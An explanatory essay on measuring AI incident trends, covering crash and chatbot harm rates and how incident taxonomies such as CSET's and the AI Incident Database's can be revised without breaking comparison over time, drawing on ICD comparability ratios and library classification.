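The result for cars is fairly convincing. American companies must report crashes above a certain severity to the road safety regulator, so the incident count depends much less on press attention. The mileage estimate for 2025 is weaker. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's published miles using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The second is Waymo's share of crash reports, which equals its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as other companies' cars. Using one estimate or the other, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 or 7.5 incidents per million miles. Both are below the 9.4 for 2024, so the rate fell in either case, though the size of the drop is uncertain. The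 calculation doesn't compare these cars with human drivers, so it leaves out any human crashes they may have prevented.

The chatbot result depends more on its assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate, which they based on OpenAI's evaluations of its own models. They assumed a failure rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% for the next two months and 8% after that. The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's figures, which they applied to every company's chatbots. If other companies improved more slowly, the true rate fell less. Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, compared with 91% for cars.

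Trends in deliberate harm are even harder to classify, because attackers don't publish how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for deepfake scams or for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. They did classify the trend for voice-cloning fraud, but only by using what they call a rather weak denominator, based on the population at risk instead of the people scammers targeted. If the number of recorded voice-cloning frauds doubled, scammers might be making twice as many calls or succeeding twice as often. A bank that logged every suspected attempt, including the payments its staff stopped, could begin to distinguish between these explanations for its own customers.

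## How should a scheme change without breaking comparison over time?

Annotators using a list of AI methods from before transformers would now have to label most incidents "other". A new list would fix this, but counts made with it would not be comparable with earlier ones. Sidhu and colleagues describe this dilemma as unsolved. Librarians and health statisticians have faced the same problem for more than a century, and some of their methods would work for AI incidents.

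### What has changed so far

CSET's taxonomy has had two versions. In the first, annotators rated the overall severity of about 100 incidents on a scale from negligible to critical. The second has no such scale, so the severity series ended with the first version.

The second version kept other fields but reworded them. Annotators using the first version recorded the basis on which harm was unevenly distributed, and chose race for 23 incidents. The equivalent field in the second version covers differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and the AI Incident Database shows race for 43 of nearly 300 incidents. The share seems to fall from 23% to about 15%. The new wording could explain the fall, but so could a different mix of incidents. Telling which would require incidents labelled under both versions. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, so neither version covers incidents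 added since then.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has expanded its tracker's list of harms from ten to 13 by adding psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker's model rates each type separately, so the counts for the original ten could continue unchanged. But a count of incidents with at least one severe harm can rise just because three types were added. The Initiative has also revised the classification tool repeatedly, which could change any of the 13 counts.

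The AI Incident Database's editors adopted new vocabulary in October 2026, including tags for AI agent systems and AI coding assistants. Atherton and McGregor don't require editors to add missing system tags every time they edit an old record. Editors should add them when the evidence is already clear, when the edit concerns that field, or as part of a planned audit. This saves a lot of work, but a chart of agent incidents may rise after October 2026 partly because older ones lack the tag.

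Counts can also change when editors tidy up names. Suppose a company has two entries in the database, one linked to 12 incidents and the other to nine, with three incidents linked to both. After an editor merges the entries, the surviving entry is linked to 18 incidents, although no incidents have been added. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this and advise them to record the date they accessed the data. The database redirects the retired entry's number to the surviving one, so old links still work.

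### How health statisticians bridge a revision

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) has been revised about every ten years since 1900, as Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) explain in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*. The tenth revision, which the United States adopted for deaths from 1999 onwards, has about 8,000 categories, compared with about 5,000 in the ninth. It also has different rules for choosing the underlying cause when a death certificate lists several.

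To measure the effect, Anderson and colleagues took deaths from 1996 that coders had already classified under the ninth revision and classified them again under the tenth. The sample contained 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of that year's total. For each cause, they calculated a **comparability ratio**:

comparability ratio = deaths under the new revision / deaths under the old revision

Septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, accounted for 17,791 deaths under the ninth revision and 21,258 under the tenth. The ratio is 1.1949, so the new revision alone raised the count by nearly 20%. One likely reason is that the tenth revision moved septic shock into this category from a chapter on ill-defined conditions.

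Analysts multiply the older figures by the comparability ratio. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* gives an example using the state's 317 septicemia deaths in 1998. Multiplying by the ratio of 1.19 gives 377, the number to compare with the 1999 count.

Without this step, some trends would be badly wrong. CDC's *Comparability Ratio*, a page from the American public health agency, gives a ratio of 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia. If the same people had died of the same illnesses in 1998 and 1999, recorded deaths from these causes would still have fallen by about 30%. Under the tenth revision, coders more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another illness and count that illness instead.

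Anderson and colleagues also had to separate changes in coding from changes in how tables group the codes. The usual table for the ninth revision combined accidents with adverse effects of medical care, while the tenth revision's table listed accidents separately. Comparing the two rows would have made accidental deaths seem to fall even if coders had classified every death the same way. The researchers therefore sorted the old codes into the new table's groups before calculating any ratios. Anyone who changes an incident database's charts and codebook together would need to regroup the old codes in the same way.

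### A ratio for AI incidents

Suppose a database's fraud category covers only scams in which money left an account, and its designers widen it to include payments that somebody stopped. Annotators label the same 200 records under both definitions. They put 40 in the old category and 50 in the new one, so the ratio is 50/40 = 1.25. The designers can then adjust the earlier years:

| Year | Definition used | Published count | Comparable count |
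|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Old | 80 | 100 |
| 2025 | Old | 96 | 120 |
| 2026 | New | 130 | 130 |

The published counts rise by 35% in 2026, but the comparable counts rise by only 8%.

Even the 8% is uncertain, because this ratio comes from 50 incidents, while the septicemia ratio comes from more than 17,000 deaths. If the new category contains all 40 old cases and ten stopped payments, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.09 to 1.44. The comparable count for 2025 could then be between about 104 and 138, so fraud might have risen or fallen in 2026. Anderson and colleagues didn't publish ratios for causes of death with too few cases, and many categories of AI incident would fail a similar test.

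### When a comparability ratio misleads

A ratio depends on the mix of cases in the records that annotators labelled twice. The invented sample had one stopped payment for every four completed frauds. Suppose that five years earlier, when banks caught fewer scams, there were 40 completed frauds and only two stopped payments. The new definition would have given 42 incidents that year, but multiplying 40 by 1.25 gives 50. If the latest year also had 50, the adjusted series would show no change and hide the increase in stopped payments.

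The mix can also vary between groups. CDC cautions that its ratios may not suit figures for a particular age, race or sex, because the causes of death differ between these groups. Similarly, a fraud ratio based mostly on American incidents may not suit a country where banks rarely publicise the scams they stop.

A ratio of 1.00 doesn't prove that a revision had no effect, because records that leave a category can offset those that join it. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* compared the codes for 2,296,922 deaths classified under both revisions. Its estimates of sensitivity for categories defined by the ninth revision ranged from 0.26 to 1.00, so only about a quarter of the deaths in the worst category matched. Specificity was above 0.98 for every category. A database should therefore publish the ratio along with the number of records that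 joined and left each category.

An entirely new kind of event has no earlier count to compare with. In April 2020, the World Health Organization told coders to attribute nearly every natural death to COVID-19 if the disease appeared in the main part of the death certificate. Harteloh (2025), in *COVID-19 as cause of death*, recoded all 51,288 Dutch certificates from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned COVID-19, leaving out accidents, suicides and violence. Under the WHO instruction, COVID-19 was the cause of 94% of the deaths, compared with 49% under the usual ICD-10 rules. The two methods gave the same result for 55% of the certificates.

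But the usual rules had never covered COVID-19, so Harteloh had to decide how they would apply. The 49% depends on treating COVID-19 like pneumonia, which coders often attribute to another illness such as dementia. Without that step, the figure is 76% and the ratio is 1.23. Designers would have to make similar guesses to work out how an older scheme would have classified incidents involving AI agents, and their ratio would depend on those guesses.

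Differences between annotators can also affect the ratios. If one person applies the old definition and another applies the new one, some of the 200 records would probably change category even if the definitions were identical. The same people should therefore apply both versions, preferably some weeks apart and without seeing their earlier labels.

### New categories are often unreliable

MEDLINE added a heading for "overdiagnosis" in 2021. The word means diagnosing a condition that would never have harmed the patient, which is different from getting the diagnosis wrong. In *Trends in use of the new MeSH term "overdiagnosis"*, Gram, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked all 227 articles filed under the heading by September 2024. In 61 of them (26.8%), the word didn't have that meaning. Most of these articles were about wrong diagnoses, and others were about false positives or unnecessary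 treatment.

Searching by the heading still worked better than searching for the word. In a sample of 109 articles that contained "overdiagnosis" but lacked the heading, only 49.5% used the word in the official sense.

The errors may not have arisen because the heading was new. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues, 2026) collects error rates for other headings. Indexers had wrongly applied "papilledema", a long-established term for a swelling of the optic nerve, to 41% of the case reports that researchers examined. The error rate for "adaptive clinical trial" was 46.7%, but only about 5% of articles that people had indexed as randomised controlled trials were something else. A category's difficulty may matter more than its age. Still, designers have no record of how often annotators misuse a new category, so they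 should treat its early counts as provisional.

Smalheiser and colleagues suggest that some errors occur because indexers accept an author's own description of a study. Annotators could make the same mistake with AI agents, since companies often use the word "agent" for marketing. Atherton and McGregor reserve the new agent tag for systems that carry out consequential tasks in several steps, and tell editors not to rely on whether a system is called an agent.

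A chart based on the heading would also make research on overdiagnosis appear to begin in 2020, when indexers first used the heading, because the National Library of Medicine doesn't add new headings to old articles. The word "overdiagnosis" first appeared in MEDLINE in 1924, and more than 5,500 articles had mentioned it by the end of 2022.

### Old categories can change their meaning

Some categories change even though nobody adds or removes anything. In *The Strange Case of Eugenics*, Tennis (2012) traced eugenics through a century of the Dewey Decimal Classification, which many libraries use to arrange their shelves. In 1911, Dewey's editors placed eugenics in biology. By the 1950s they had removed it from the sciences, and in later editions they put it under social problems and ethics. As a result, libraries could no longer classify a new book defending eugenics as biology in the same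 place as the older ones.

The editors later reused one of the old numbers, 575.6, for the reproductive parts of plants. A library that never moved its older books can therefore have books on eugenics and plant reproduction under the same number. An incident database can avoid this by giving every category a permanent identifier and never reusing it. The AI Incident Database already asks for unique category identifiers in the taxonomies it hosts, but its policy doesn't mention dated versions. Its page for the first version of CSET's taxonomy calls it the second edition, apparently because someone copied the text.

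Faceted schemes don't prevent this kind of drift. *Methodological Challenges in Scheme Versioning and Subject Ontogeny Research* (Tennis, 2016) points out that Ranganathan planned for new subjects but assumed that existing ones would keep their meaning. "Civil engineering" didn't mean quite the same thing in 2016 as in 1933. AI terms can drift much faster. A chatbot that could only answer questions in 2022 may be able to send emails and spend money in 2026, so a rising count for "chatbots" could reflect both more failures and a wider range of things that can fail. Atherton and McGregor likewise warn against assuming that a product with the same name in both years is technically the same.

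Designers can limit drift in the meaning of categories by defining them in terms of what a system did, such as sending a message without permission. They can also ask annotators who haven't seen the earlier labels to relabel some old records every year. If the new labels differ, annotators have probably changed how they interpret the categories, even if the codebook hasn't changed.

### Which changes do the most damage?

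The table lists changes in roughly increasing order of the harm they do to comparison.

| Change | What happens to the series | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Add a facet | Existing series continue; the new one starts late | Date the version and label a random sample of old records |
| Split a category | The old total continues if the parts fit inside it exactly | Give the parts new identifiers and publish a crosswalk |
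| Merge categories | The combined series can go back in time, but the detailed ones stop | Keep the old labels and retire their identifiers |
| Redefine a category | The series breaks although its name stays the same | Give it a new identifier and publish a ratio from double-coded records |
| Change the annotator or model | Every series can shift, although no definition has changed | Run both on the same records, or reclassify everything |

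Splitting or merging categories preserves comparison over time only if their combined boundaries stay the same. If designers split fraud into "voice-cloning fraud" and "other fraud", annotators may start using the more specific label for calls they previously filed under misinformation. The two new categories would then contain more records than the old one. Merges cause a different problem when a record can have several labels. If 30 records involve privacy, 20 involve surveillance and 8 involve both, the merged category contains 42 records, not 50, so software has to recount the records instead of adding the old totals.

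A crosswalk shows where each old category went, but a tidy table can hide a redefinition. CSET's levels of autonomy seem to match one to one:

| First version | Second version | Match |
|---|---|---|
| High: no human takes part in carrying out the action | Level 1: no human oversight at the time | Close |
| Medium: the system decides and a human oversees the resulting action | Level 2: a human watches and can override the system in real time | Partial |
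| Low: the system advises and a human decides and acts | Level 3: the system advises and a human chooses whether to proceed | Close |
| Overall severity | No equivalent | None |

If a manager reviews an automated decision the next morning, that could count as oversight under "medium", but not under Level 2, which requires someone to be watching at the time. Some medium incidents therefore belong in Level 1. The numbering can also mislead, because Level 1 is the most autonomous. A crosswalk should mark each match as exact, partial or missing, and designers need double-coded records wherever a match is partial.

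A change of annotator is the most dangerous kind because readers may not notice it. As the election example showed, a more careful annotator can make the measured share of a rare category fall sharply while the true share stays the same. Harteloh notes that statisticians also double-code records when they move from manual to automated coding. Database maintainers should do this whenever they change a model or prompt, and they should do it before the change because companies eventually withdraw old models.

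A database that uses a language model can also reclassify its whole history. This is impractical for human annotators, but running a model on 1,600 incidents is fairly cheap. Every year then falls under one definition, so readers can compare years without a ratio. But the model may make more mistakes on older incidents, and reports from 2016 may not contain the facts that a new category requires. Experts should check a random sample from several periods. The database should also keep the earlier labels with their dates, so that readers can reproduce a chart published before the change.

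### When should designers revise a scheme?

Fixed triggers would stop designers from revising a scheme whenever a new technology attracts attention, or from putting off a revision because it is a lot of work. Four seem practical:

- **The share of "other" keeps growing.** Designers could review a facet if "other" exceeds 10% of new records for two consecutive quarters. A single quarter isn't enough. With 148 new records, as in AIID's three months in 2026, a share of 10% has a margin of about five percentage points.
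- **Agreement falls.** Monthly audits are too small to judge separately, so designers should combine several months and look for a category that has clearly become worse.
- **Annotators keep disputing the same boundary.** A few similar disputes about AI agents may reveal a gap before it affects the agreement score.
- **Readers need a distinction that the scheme can't make.** A new law might require one, although a rule that uses the stored facts may be enough.

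In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) applied a taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk to the actions described in 6,893 news articles about incidents. Of the 23,994 labels they assigned, 9,629 (40%) fitted none of the existing categories, so they added four, including legal enforcement and "avoidance and denial". The taxonomy may have been unsuited to the articles rather than out of date. Its designers had drawn it from 13 published frameworks, mostly about how organisations should manage risk, while the articles described what people did after something had gone wrong. If the share of labels that fit no category is high from the start, that suggests the scheme doesn't suit the material, while a growing share is better evidence that the incidents have changed.

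When a language model labels the incidents, the size of the "other" category is not enough to show when the scheme needs revising. As the security study showed, a model may put unfamiliar cases into popular categories, which would keep "other" small even if the scheme fitted badly. People should therefore also read a random sample of the model's labels and mark the cases that fit no category.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the triggers. The AI Incident Database prefers taxonomies from organisations that intend to maintain them and apply them to new incidents, but CSET's departure shows that an outside group may stop doing this work. A host could ask each group to name a maintainer and plan how it would hand over the codebook, labels and double-coded records. For every revision, the maintainer should publish the date, the reason, the crosswalk and the effect on existing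 counts.

### Frequent small changes or rare large ones?

The National Library of Medicine updates its medical headings every year, while the United States used the ninth revision of the ICD for two decades. Annual updates let indexers name new subjects quickly, and each change is easier to understand. Rare revisions give analysts long, uninterrupted series, but annotators have to use outdated categories between revisions. A long wait can also lead to emergency exceptions like the COVID-19 instruction, which Harteloh thinks coders should have avoided because it made the statistics inconsistent.

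Frequent redefinitions are especially burdensome for a small database. Labelling 300 records on eight facets takes about 40 hours at one minute per facet, and the designers need new labels for every revision. Uncertainty also accumulates, because comparing the first year with the last means multiplying all the ratios between them. If a category went through five revisions, each with a ratio as uncertain as the 1.25 for fraud, the combined ratio could be about 27% too low or 36% too high.

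The best schedule probably depends on the type of change. Designers could add facets and make clean splits once a year, since these leave existing totals intact. They could save merges and redefinitions for a revision about every three years, with a double-coded sample large enough for the main categories. If something new can't wait, they could add a provisional label alongside the existing ones, so annotators could test it without removing records from any current series. Rewording an unclear rule should count as a redefinition if it changes the labels on a test sample.

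Scheme changes and model changes should happen at different times. MEDLINE introduced the heading "overdiagnosis" while it was also moving from human to automatic indexing, so it is hard to tell how much of the heading's error rate comes from the new definition and how much from the new method. If a database must change both at once, its staff can run the old model with the old scheme, the old model with the new scheme, and the new model with the new scheme on the same records. Comparing the results in that order shows how much each change affected the counts.
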